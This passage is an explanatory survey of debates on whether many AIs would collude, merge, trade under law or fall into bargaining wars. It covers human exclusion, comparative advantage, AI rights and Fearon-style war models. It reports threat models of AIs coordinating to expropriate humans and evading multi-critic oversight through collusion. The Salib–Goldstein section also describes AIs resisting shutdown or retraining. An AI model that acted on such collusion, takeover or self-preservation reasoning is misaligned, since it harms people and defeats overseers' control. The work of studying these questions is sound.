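Drexler has suggested several ways to make collusion harder. People can ask a variety of AIs for competing proposals and use a variety of critics, any one of which could expose a bad proposal. They can also use copies with no memory of earlier tasks and tell each copy only what its task requires. Such a copy doesn't know whom it is dealing with and may never get a chance to receive what it was promised. The staple AI avoids part of this problem by making its offer to any inspector, but an inspector that can't verify the offer has no reason to accept it.

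### Whether humans could join

Humans could be left out of a deal because AIs would have trouble verifying them, as footnote 98 says, or because humans would have trouble verifying AIs, as *AGI Ruin* says. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the second point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to make their trustworthiness easy to see, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI, as in Dai's proposal. Humans invited to help supervise would probably be unable to design a trustworthy mind themselves, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

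In the discussion with Drexler, Yudkowsky added that humans could negotiate with a single AI if they understood AIs well enough to join their coalition, and would not need many AIs to play off against each other.

Humans have other ways to make promises, such as courts and contracts, and an AI could look up whether they had kept their word in the past. AIs plotting against humans can't take each other to court, and each knows that the other is willing to lie. Revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning, partly because they had destroyed the laws that might have restrained them. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs could trust each other on words alone, but it matters much less if they can read each other's minds.

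Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect an AI that robs humans to lose its reputation among other AIs. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would steal from his neighbours. The comparison works only if AIs see humans much as people see hens, which is more plausible for superintelligences than for AIs roughly as capable as humans.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, thought that AIs at that earlier stage were unlikely to cooperate so closely. Evolution has selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and he expected developers to put less emphasis on such skills in AIs. Hidden code and the lack of an explicit utility function could also hinder merging. He therefore expected some delay before AIs adopted anything like a shared utility function, and thought humans might have enough bargaining power in the meantime to get some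 of their values into it. He couldn't predict how long the delay would last, and he was nervous because it was hard to analyse.

### Whether humans have anything to offer

In the hundred-AI example, humans have no resources to trade, because the AIs' holdings already add up to 100 percent. But humans could still offer their labour. This might be enough because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

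In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives an example of trade between two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries end up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

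The calculation assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes each party can choose to be left alone. It shows that trading is at least as good as not interacting, but one party might do better still by killing the other and taking its property. Suppose a human farm produces goods worth 1 to an AI, and the AI could use the same land and sunlight to produce goods worth 100. As long as the farmer keeps the land, both can gain from trade. If the AI can take the land, it gains 99 by doing so. Yudkowsky made a similar point about horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars arrived because a horse's work no longer always paid for its hay.

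The history of European colonists in America gives some support to both sides. *Comparative Advantage and AI* rejects the claim that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. But the trade didn't prevent the colonists from taking most of the land.

Another hope is that AIs with the resources of a whole solar system would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied that this would still mean giving up some resources. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its output by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. He might if he cared about the stranger, and AIs might likewise spare Earth if they cared about something living there.

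Humans might be in a better position if the AIs were at odds. If the hundred AIs had formed two evenly matched blocs on the brink of war, even a little human help might decide the winner, so each bloc would have a reason to offer humans something in return. But humans would need a way to make the winner keep its side of the deal afterwards, and they would again be relying on a promise they couldn't check or enforce.

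Owning most of the property at the start might not protect humans either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, though they can't say when or how. This is a strong argument if AIs are as far above humans as humans are above mice. It applies less to the years before that, when AIs might still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories.

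### Lawyers, cats and the Amish

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a future in which many people have access to powerful AI and a balance of power among the AIs allows the law to work. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to verify each other, or to build systems they all trusted, would form a natural coalition without humans, so the balance of power would exist only among the AIs.

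D'Angelo replied that lawyers are in much the same position. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the people they represent. They could collude against those people, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky objected that lawyers could not casually wipe out everyone else. D'Angelo thought that lawyers wouldn't want to even if they could, because it would go against their values and leave them worse off.

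Yudkowsky agreed about the lawyers, but said that nobody had solved the problem of building even one AI that felt that way, and that without such an AI the coalition would have no practical reason to protect people. The comparison shows that rivals who could collude don't always do so. But lawyers have two reasons to hold back that a paperclip maximizer would lack once it no longer needed human workers: they need clients, and they live in the society they would harm.

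D'Angelo then asked why AIs would want to kill everyone, which doesn't follow from leaving humans out of a deal. Yudkowsky answered that humans might build new superintelligences that would compete for resources, that the AIs might boil the oceans while using them to cool fusion plants and computers, and that the AIs might want the atoms in human bodies. D'Angelo thought it would be much easier to stop humans from building AIs than to kill them all, that such powerful AIs could easily preserve humanity, and that atoms were not scarce. He compared humans to ants, which he might kill in his house but would not hunt down outside. Another participant replied that killing opponents is the easiest way to stop them when the gap in power is large enough. Neither side estimated how hard it would be to stop, kill or preserve humans, so the exchange didn't settle what AIs indifferent to humans would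 do.

McCluskey looked for examples of groups that differ in how well they cooperate. Cats have done surprisingly well at getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care, but humans also work together to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in that. Kindergartners might want more cookies than their teacher allows. They could organize in principle, but one class has little bargaining power, and its members move on within a year.

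The Amish, a religious group who keep apart from much of modern life, are a more hopeful case. Although they are a much weaker group, they get lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. An Amish person who starts a lawsuit will almost certainly have to leave the community. Humans might similarly get good terms from AIs by finding some promise that AIs could trust without reading human minds. McCluskey added that the Amish thrive in North America but failed to keep their way of life going in Europe, so their position isn't secure even among fellow humans.

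AIs might also harm people without breaking any agreement. McCluskey pointed out that all AIs give off heat, and that enough of them would eventually make the Earth barely habitable for people. A rule that all dealings must be voluntary might not prevent this, because someone would have to decide whether waste heat counts as a dealing. He expected the truth to lie between Yudkowsky's view and the hope that many different AIs would keep each other in check, and he found the uncertainty frightening.

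### One friendly AI in a hundred

Yudkowsky's argument has always allowed an exception for AIs that value humans for their own sake. Under the rule in footnote 100, humans get a millionth of the universe if one AI in a million is on their side. One friendly AI among the hundred would therefore secure 1 percent for them, far more than enough to keep people alive. If the AIs were dividing up the Sun's output, the friendly AI could supply all of Earth's sunlight with about one part in 22 million of its share. If only one AI in a million were friendly, it would need about one part in 2,200.

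These figures depend on the friendly AI having as much bargaining power as any other. Suppose a war among the hundred would destroy half of everything. An ordinary AI might expect to end up with 0.5 percent of the original total, but the friendly AI might expect only 0.1 percent, because it would have to shield humans as well as itself. If all hundred make peace and equally divide the half that war would have destroyed, the friendly AI gets about 0.6 percent and each of the others gets slightly more than 1 percent.

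The friendly AI could also lose heavily if another AI controlled Earth. The sunlight might be worth very little to that AI, but once it knew how much the friendly AI cared about the people living there, it could demand nearly the whole 1 percent for leaving them alone. The rule also assumes that the AIs divide resources in proportion to their numbers. If they merged into one AI that maximized a weighted sum of linear utilities, the human-friendly goal could get nothing.

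Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same rule in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another part of the online supplement. If people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they might get a tenth of the universe by building many different AIs and hoping that the good ones would strike a deal on humanity's behalf. But Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near that success rate, because they grow AIs through training rather than choosing their goals directly. In their view, a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals would be no help. In a footnote to the 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared getting human values nearly right to dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to him.

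How much it helps humans to have many AIs depends on each AI's chance of being friendly and on whether those chances are independent. If each of the hundred AIs had an independent 1 percent chance of being friendly, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was. The average share for humans would still be 1 percent, the same as if a single AI with a 1 percent chance of being friendly took everything. But most people would much prefer a good chance of a small share to a small chance of everything. If each AI's chance were one in a million, there would be only a 0.01 percent chance that any of the hundred was friendly.

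McCluskey considered a more favourable case, in which every AI has roughly human values with its own random mistakes. With enough AIs of equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out and the AIs would agree on something close to what humans want. But he thought it wildly optimistic to expect the mistakes to be mostly unrelated. If developers used similar data and training methods for all hundred AIs, they could all share the same mistake.

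## The view that AIs would trade under common law

Yudkowsky expected AIs to keep a peace among themselves that excluded humans. Hanson thought that the peace could include humans if the AIs kept it by law. On this view, the hundred AIs would stay separate and keep their different goals. They would deal with each other under a "common" law, meaning one that everyone shared, with property, contracts and courts that also protected humans.

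### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson (2009) wrote *Prefer Law to Values* in response to a workshop where most of the two dozen experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they already knew and liked, work that suited them, cheap goods, and safety from theft and violence. Hardly anyone would choose by looking up the inhabitants' answers to a values survey. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about finding work but just as much about safety.

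Hanson thought that while AIs are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once AIs are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell. Humans will depend on the AIs respecting their property, but even a modest "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life in such a rich world. This argument assumes that AIs use the same law with humans as with each other. If the paperclip AI relies on courts to protect its holdings from the pi AI, it has a reason not to weaken those courts by robbing a human.

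Hanson added in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that different values can make neighbours easier to live with. For example, someone who wants a sea view is better off if the rich people nearby prefer mountains. This is less reassuring about AIs, since almost any goal requires matter and energy. His stronger point was that large-scale peace among strangers relies on making commitments and monitoring important acts, and very little on empathy. He recommended that humans and AIs live intermingled, under institutions that treat them as alike as possible.

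One commenter asked why people who could build AIs to value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, answered that it is easier to check whether an agent follows a rule than whether it has a particular goal. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers the toilet breaks the law requires, but it is practically impossible to work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values.

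Grace nevertheless thought that an AI that shared a person's values would be worth far more to them than one that merely traded with them. She compared the difference to that between trading with the world economy and having a world economy devoted to pleasing you. In the hundred-AI example, an AI with human values would use its whole 1 percent for what humans want, while a trading partner would give only what the trade required. She still expected law to matter more than shared values in practice, unless one AI became so powerful that only its programmer had a say.

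### Why war is the default

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turn the legal argument into a two-player game between humans and AIs. The AIs in the game are too strong for humans to control reliably, but not strong enough to win a war without risk.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has a reason to shut the first AI down or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The AI would then achieve little of what it wants, so it has a reason to resist. Each side also has a reason to attack as hard as it can, because a surviving opponent might strike back. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

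| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the arms race between the two neighbours, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other kinds of game might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

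Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, since an AI that already expects to lose everything has nothing more to fear. A right not to be switched off might help, but in the model it would be fragile. Suppose humans respect this right but make the AIs work for them. The AIs will accept this only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get from war, and humans will prefer it to leaving the AIs alone only if they get more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, for example with 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans, but not if there is only 3,999. Humans also lose whatever the right gives the AIs, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

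### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. The right to make contracts matters most. In an ordinary sale without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0. An honest sale is worth 3 to each, and if neither side performs, each gets 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so no sale happens. If a court can make a cheater pay compensation, cheating an honest partner leaves both with 2, and each does better by being honest.

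Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But an AI could sell humans a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that deal. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue if someone smashed its computers.

Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can go on indefinitely, whereas a war to the finish happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

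That total gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With these payoffs, that holds only if the discount is very small. If a gain loses 0.1 percent of its value for each round of delay, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. For trade to be the better choice, the loss has to be below 0.06 percent per round. If the two sides trade daily, future gains can lose about a fifth of their value per year, a limit that a patient AI could plausibly meet. If they trade once a year, there can be almost no discounting.

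Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for everyone, but only if each player expects the others to cooperate. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose trade only if the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If it is worth 30,000, a 4 percent chance is enough. Granting the rights could make trade more likely by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

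In Filan's 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib said that the model fails if both sides can foresee a date when war will become inevitable. Each would want to strike shortly before that date, then shortly before the other's early strike, and so on back to the present. He thought people should be "medium worried" about this, but noted that people, companies and countries usually behave as though their dealings could continue indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources and Guatemala could not stop it, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee because even an easy war has costs.

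Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Some of this effect may come from familiarity or goodwill, which a paperclip maximizer would not have.

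The payoffs don't depend on either player being human, so two of the hundred AIs could play the same game if the other ninety-eight supported a court. Both would have plenty to sell. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep all their activities private. A sudden jump in ability could change the payoffs and make earlier promises less credible. Their argument is therefore weakest for the self-improving AIs this question is about.

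### What AIs would pay for human work

Humans could sell AIs their land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein recognize that this trade ends once the resources are sold. After that, peace through trade depends on human work remaining valuable to AIs, and Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to argue that it would.

In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty takes an hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers so that it can use its chips to find primes. The better it becomes at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by using those chips for anything else.

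But Alice may also get faster at tax returns. If she needs only 36 seconds, doing her own return costs her $10, so she will hire Betty only for less than $10 an hour. Both can still gain if Betty has no better offer, but Betty may not be able to live on that wage. In general, the most an AI will pay for an hour of human work is the value of an hour on one of its chips, divided by the number of human hours that the chip can replace in that time.

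| Value of one chip-hour | Human hours it replaces | Most the AI would pay per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | $50 |
| $100 | 100 | $1 |
| $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

If people need $5 per hour of work to survive, those in the middle row starve even though the trade benefits both sides. Workers might do well again, as in the last row, if the AI finds a much better use for its chips. These wages are upper limits, and competition among workers could push actual wages lower. If AIs can cheaply make more chips, an extra chip-hour will also be worth less.

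The value of human work to AIs also depends on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep its value if AIs are short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If AIs are short of energy, keeping a worker alive uses energy they need, so an AI would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve.

Filan pressed Salib on wages too low to live on, and on AIs so advanced that explaining a task to a human would take more effort than doing it themselves. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted more research on how likely they are. He said the model works only if neither side finds it obvious that useful trade will soon run out. In the meantime, an AI with property has something to lose, so the law can fine it or make its rights conditional on accepting limits, perhaps including slower self-improvement.

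Hanson's retirees don't need wages because humans can save and own property, unlike the horses that cars replaced. If the economy doubled every year and someone's savings kept pace, $10,000 would become about $10 million in ten years. But AIs would lose no valuable future trade by taking the property of retirees who have little left to sell. The repeated game therefore gives these retirees hardly any protection, and they have to rely on the AIs wanting to uphold property law for the AIs' own sake.

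### Who would uphold the law

Barnett thinks most AIs would want to trade under common law. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposed giving AIs legal freedoms, arguing that even AIs with strange goals would then have less reason to deceive people. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability that stole or cheated would risk being imprisoned or switched off, which would stop it making paperclips. If it could own property, it could openly buy paperclips or build a factory. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that want to steal for its own sake, but he expects such goals to be rare.

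One critic objected that an AI with an ordinary goal would still break the law whenever it expected to gain from doing so. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly causing a disaster that killed many people, with a 40 percent chance of being caught and losing everything. Its average outcome would be 1.2 times its present wealth. Barnett replied that in the near term such a disaster would damage the economy and provoke a strong human reaction, and that later humans would have too little power to be worth attacking, just as hunter-gatherers are rarely an obstacle to anyone today. This answers the worry that AIs would see humans as a threat, but AIs might still want the land humans live on.

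The critic also pointed out that most people follow rules without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Courts can rely on this because most judges, police officers and soldiers are honest. If they were all looking for profitable crimes, someone else would have to police them.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace gave two reasons why law might hold even among agents without such scruples. She described law as a large group's promise to side with whoever is being dominated. To rob a minority, an agent would have to persuade agents holding most of the power to change sides at the same time. Anyone it approached could report it, and might be punished for keeping quiet.

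Her other reason is that successful robbers set a precedent that can be used against them. *The case for AI property rights* likewise argues that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. Suppose 51 of the hundred AIs rob the other 49, and the fighting destroys a fifth of everything. The winners then have almost 1.6 percent each. If 26 of them then rob the other 25, and this pattern continues with the same losses, the original 51 will average about 0.8 percent after four rounds, counting the first. An AI that isn't sure of being on the winning side each time would do better to keep its original 1 percent.

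Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the online book *Gaming the Future*, likewise relies on many powers holding each other in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. In a large system, a small player benefits from rules that let it draw on everyone else's work. According to the chapter, this no longer holds if one player grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is. A hundred AIs with 1 percent each are far from that point, but they would be close to it if they formed two blocs of fifty.

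### A law that leaves humans out

AIs' fear of being robbed next protects humans only if robbing humans would make AIs feel less safe from each other. Grace worried that if a clear line divided humans from AIs, each AI might expect the others to join in robbing humans, which would make joining less risky. The AIs might also see the robbery as a special case, and so have less reason to fear that one of them would be next. She therefore hoped for a great variety of AIs and human-AI combinations that would blur the line, much as Hanson hoped that humans and AIs would live intermingled.

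Suppose the hundred AIs own 95 percent of everything and humans own the rest. Taking the human share would raise each AI's share from 0.95 percent to 1 percent. This would not be worth the risk if there were more than a 10 percent chance of it setting off wars in which each AI lost half of what it had. The chance of war might be much smaller if the AIs could credibly agree that the robbery was a single exception.

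Dai's view that AIs will coordinate easily is therefore a serious problem for Hanson's plan. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he concluded that the prospect of AIs merging would probably make it futile to preserve human law for the AI era. Even without merging, AIs that could easily negotiate and check new agreements could keep strict property law for each other and withdraw it from humans. Dai also expected AIs to live apart from humans for efficiency and to invent institutions suited to their own minds, which humans would find hard to join.

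The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, supports part of this. It argues that people value the rule of law largely because they can process only limited information, tend to be biased, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers without rules. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value it.

Hanson replied to Dai that, historically, law, trade and treaties have done far more to keep the peace with powerful foreigners than attempts to change their values through education or propaganda. Another commenter objected to this comparison because foreigners arrive with their values already formed, whereas people create AIs and might shape their values from the start, as they do with children.

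Dai thought securing peace was at least as hard as getting AIs' values right. He also thought peace would bring humans only a small share of the future, whereas AIs with the right values would give them all of it. Hanson thought humans had almost no chance of getting all of it. He described the disagreement as one of emphasis, since both law and good values could help. But preserving law helps humans only if AIs continue to need it, and Hanson's examples are all of people and nations that found it hard to do without law.

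## The view that capable AIs could still fail to agree

Merging, forming a coalition without humans, and trading under law all require AIs to reach agreements. But even very capable AIs might fail to agree and end up in wars that leave them all worse off than a deal they could have made.

The classic account of how capable agents can fail to agree is about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur when both sides lose so much by fighting. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Irrational leaders might overlook this, and selfish ones might not care because other people suffer the losses. Fearon wanted to know why leaders who are neither irrational nor selfish would ever fight, and the same question applies to very capable AIs.

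### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose two of the hundred AIs, A and B, both claim the same 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the other 80. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth an average of 48 units to A and 32 to B. Any split of the 100 units that gives A more than 48 but less than 68 is better for both than war.

Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting would lose A and its opponent *a* and *b* as shares of what is at stake, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Here *p* is 0.6 and the losses are 0.12 and 0.08, so the range is 0.48 to 0.68. Its width equals the combined losses from war, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

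Several common explanations of war are therefore incomplete. No world government stops states from fighting, and no ruler would stop the hundred AIs, but that doesn't explain why two sides would reject a deal they both prefer to war. One side may expect to profit from war, but that doesn't explain it either, because a deal can give that side even more.

Fearon's result assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes want. But Fearon thought that indivisible prizes rarely explained wars by themselves, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

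Spite is harder to overcome. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents involved. The paper came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Researchers there worry that training could produce AIs that want their rivals to lose, leaving no outcome that all of them would prefer to conflict. If A and B each count every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit, the bargaining range shrinks to between about 55 and 61. If each counts it as a loss of a whole unit, the range disappears.

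### Why the parties can't simply compare notes

Even without spite, the range of acceptable splits can disappear if the parties disagree about who would win. Suppose B privately thinks it has a 70 percent chance. It expects 56 units from war, while A still expects 48. These add up to 104, so no split of 100 satisfies both. If the disagreement were smaller, with B putting its chance at 60 percent, each would expect 48 and a deal would still be possible, with 4 units to spare.

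The two AIs should realize that they can't both be right, since their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130 percent. Fearon used Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If the AIs disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't, such as the quality of a secret weapon. If they shared what they know, they could find a deal that both prefer to war. For private information to explain a war, something must also stop them from sharing it.

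Fearon's answer was that each side has a reason to mislead the other. This can cause war even when both agree about who would win. Suppose A knows that war is worth 48 to itself but is unsure how much B minds fighting. War might be worth 32 to B, or only 12 if it would also ruin some project of B's. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A asks for 68, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 88, B accepts only if war is worth 12 to B. If A thinks this is 60 percent likely, the larger demand gets A 72 on average, so A makes it and runs a 40 percent risk of war.

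A can't find out how much B minds fighting by asking. B gets 32 instead of 12 if it seems ready to fight, so it will claim to be ready whether it is or not. A similar problem arose in July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

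Actions are more convincing than words when a weaker or less determined party would not take them. States mobilize troops or sign alliances for this reason. But actions that raise the risk of war are often the most convincing, because only a party willing to fight would accept that risk.

Sometimes a party hides its strength instead. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this. A state that reveals its plans also gives its enemy a chance to prepare for them.

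AIs might find it especially hard to judge each other's strength. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that humans and AIs are likely to disagree about their relative power, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war would involve new kinds of weapons. Both reasons also apply to a war between two AIs, although AIs might be better than humans at measuring AI capabilities.

### Two rules for a fair split

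Two AIs that know everything about each other still have to choose a point in the bargaining range. They could settle this with a rule, but they would have to agree on which rule.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed choosing the best deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their own maximum gain, meaning the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Neither rule depends on the scale on which an agent measures its utility, so neither requires deciding how many digits of pi are worth one paperclip, a question that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

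In the war example, the two rules give the same split. Each side could gain at most 20, and each gets 10 more than it expects from war, so A gets 58 and B gets 42.

Now suppose A and B can share 100 units if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. A can use all 100, but B can use at most 50. Each unit is worth 1 to the agent that uses it.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product of gains | Share of largest possible gain |
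|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | A 50%, B 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | 2,222 | 67% each |

A could object that Nash's rule gives B everything it could want and A only half. B could answer that both rules would give each of them 50 if B could use all 100 units, and that it shouldn't get 17 fewer units because it lost options nobody would have chosen. Both arguments are reasonable, and greater intelligence alone doesn't make an AI more likely to accept its rival's. If each insists on the rule that favours it, A demands 67 units and B demands 50. Together they demand 117, more than the 100 available, so both get nothing.

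AIs that use the same rule can also make incompatible demands if they estimate the disagreement point differently. In the war example, suppose A thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and B thinks the chances are even. Under Nash's rule, A asks for 58 and B asks for 50. They can't both get what they ask for, even though both would prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 60 to war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same difficulty in Chicken, a game in which each of two players can dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each gets −9. Tossing a coin to decide who dares gives each player 3 on average, far better than a crash. But if each player expects the other to swerve, each expects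 to get 5 by daring and turns down the coin toss. Even a player who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim to expect it.

### Racing to commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AIs might try to make binding commitments as early as possible, much as a driver can win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. He was concerned with agents that decide purely by expected consequences. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the other to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes, so whichever agent commits first gets its way.

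Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and a war over 100 units would leave each with 40 on average. If A irrevocably demands 59 and B learns of this before making its own commitment, B does better to accept 41 than to fight for 40. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If both commit to 59 before learning what the other has done, they fight. A does better to commit unless it thinks B is more than 90 percent likely to do the same. If both reason this way and each commits 90 percent of the time, they go to war 81 percent of the time and get about 42 each on average, barely more than the 40 they would expect from war.

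Kokotajlo argued that even very clever AIs might not foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have done their best thinking. As a group they would gain from thinking longer, but each wants to commit while it can still influence the others. In one of his examples, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into all-out war.

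AI A could promise to drop its demand if it clashed with AI B's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) explains why this may not help. If B knows that A will back down, B can demand as much as it likes. So both may prefer to make demands that they can't withdraw.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) allows for more complicated commitments. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other AI would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. An AI might also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, because nobody gains by making threats that it won't hear. But the other AI can do the same, and then both may commit to incompatible demands, such as 50 percent and 70 percent of what they are dividing.

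Yudkowsky doubted that sensible agents would get into such races. He said that if someone demands $6 of a $10 prize and he thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other party then gets less than $5 on average and has no reason to ask for more. When refusal leads to a war worth 40 to each side, B must refuse more often. B must accept A's demand for 59 no more than about 52 percent of the time to make it worth less to A than a fair 50. If A expects this, it will not make the demand.

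This policy works well between AIs that agree on what is fair. If they disagree, it makes conflict less likely but doesn't prevent it. In the example with the two rules, B would accept A's demand for 67 slightly less than three-quarters of the time, and otherwise both would get nothing. The policy also requires B to sometimes choose a war worth 40 over an offer of 41, which an agent that looks only at consequences won't do unless it has made a binding commitment beforehand.

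Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be like that. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been working on the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either.

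### AIs that do what their owners want

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that AIs could go to war even if people succeed in giving them good goals. They consider AIs that are intent-aligned, meaning that each tries to do what its human overseers want. If each of the hundred AIs were aligned with a different group of people, they would still have to bargain for resources on behalf of those groups.

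Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) focuses on wars that none of the AIs' overseers would approve of after careful thought. An aligned AI might start such a war because it lacks a skill needed for cooperation. For example, its developers might have chosen a design that can't make believable promises and have no time to replace it.

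An aligned AI might also misunderstand how its overseers want it to bargain. They may never have told it how much risk of war they would accept for a larger share, or which splits they consider fair. It could ask them, but the answer would come too late if it had already made an irrevocable commitment, and a catastrophe might have left them unable to answer. The AI might even have unintentionally changed what they want.

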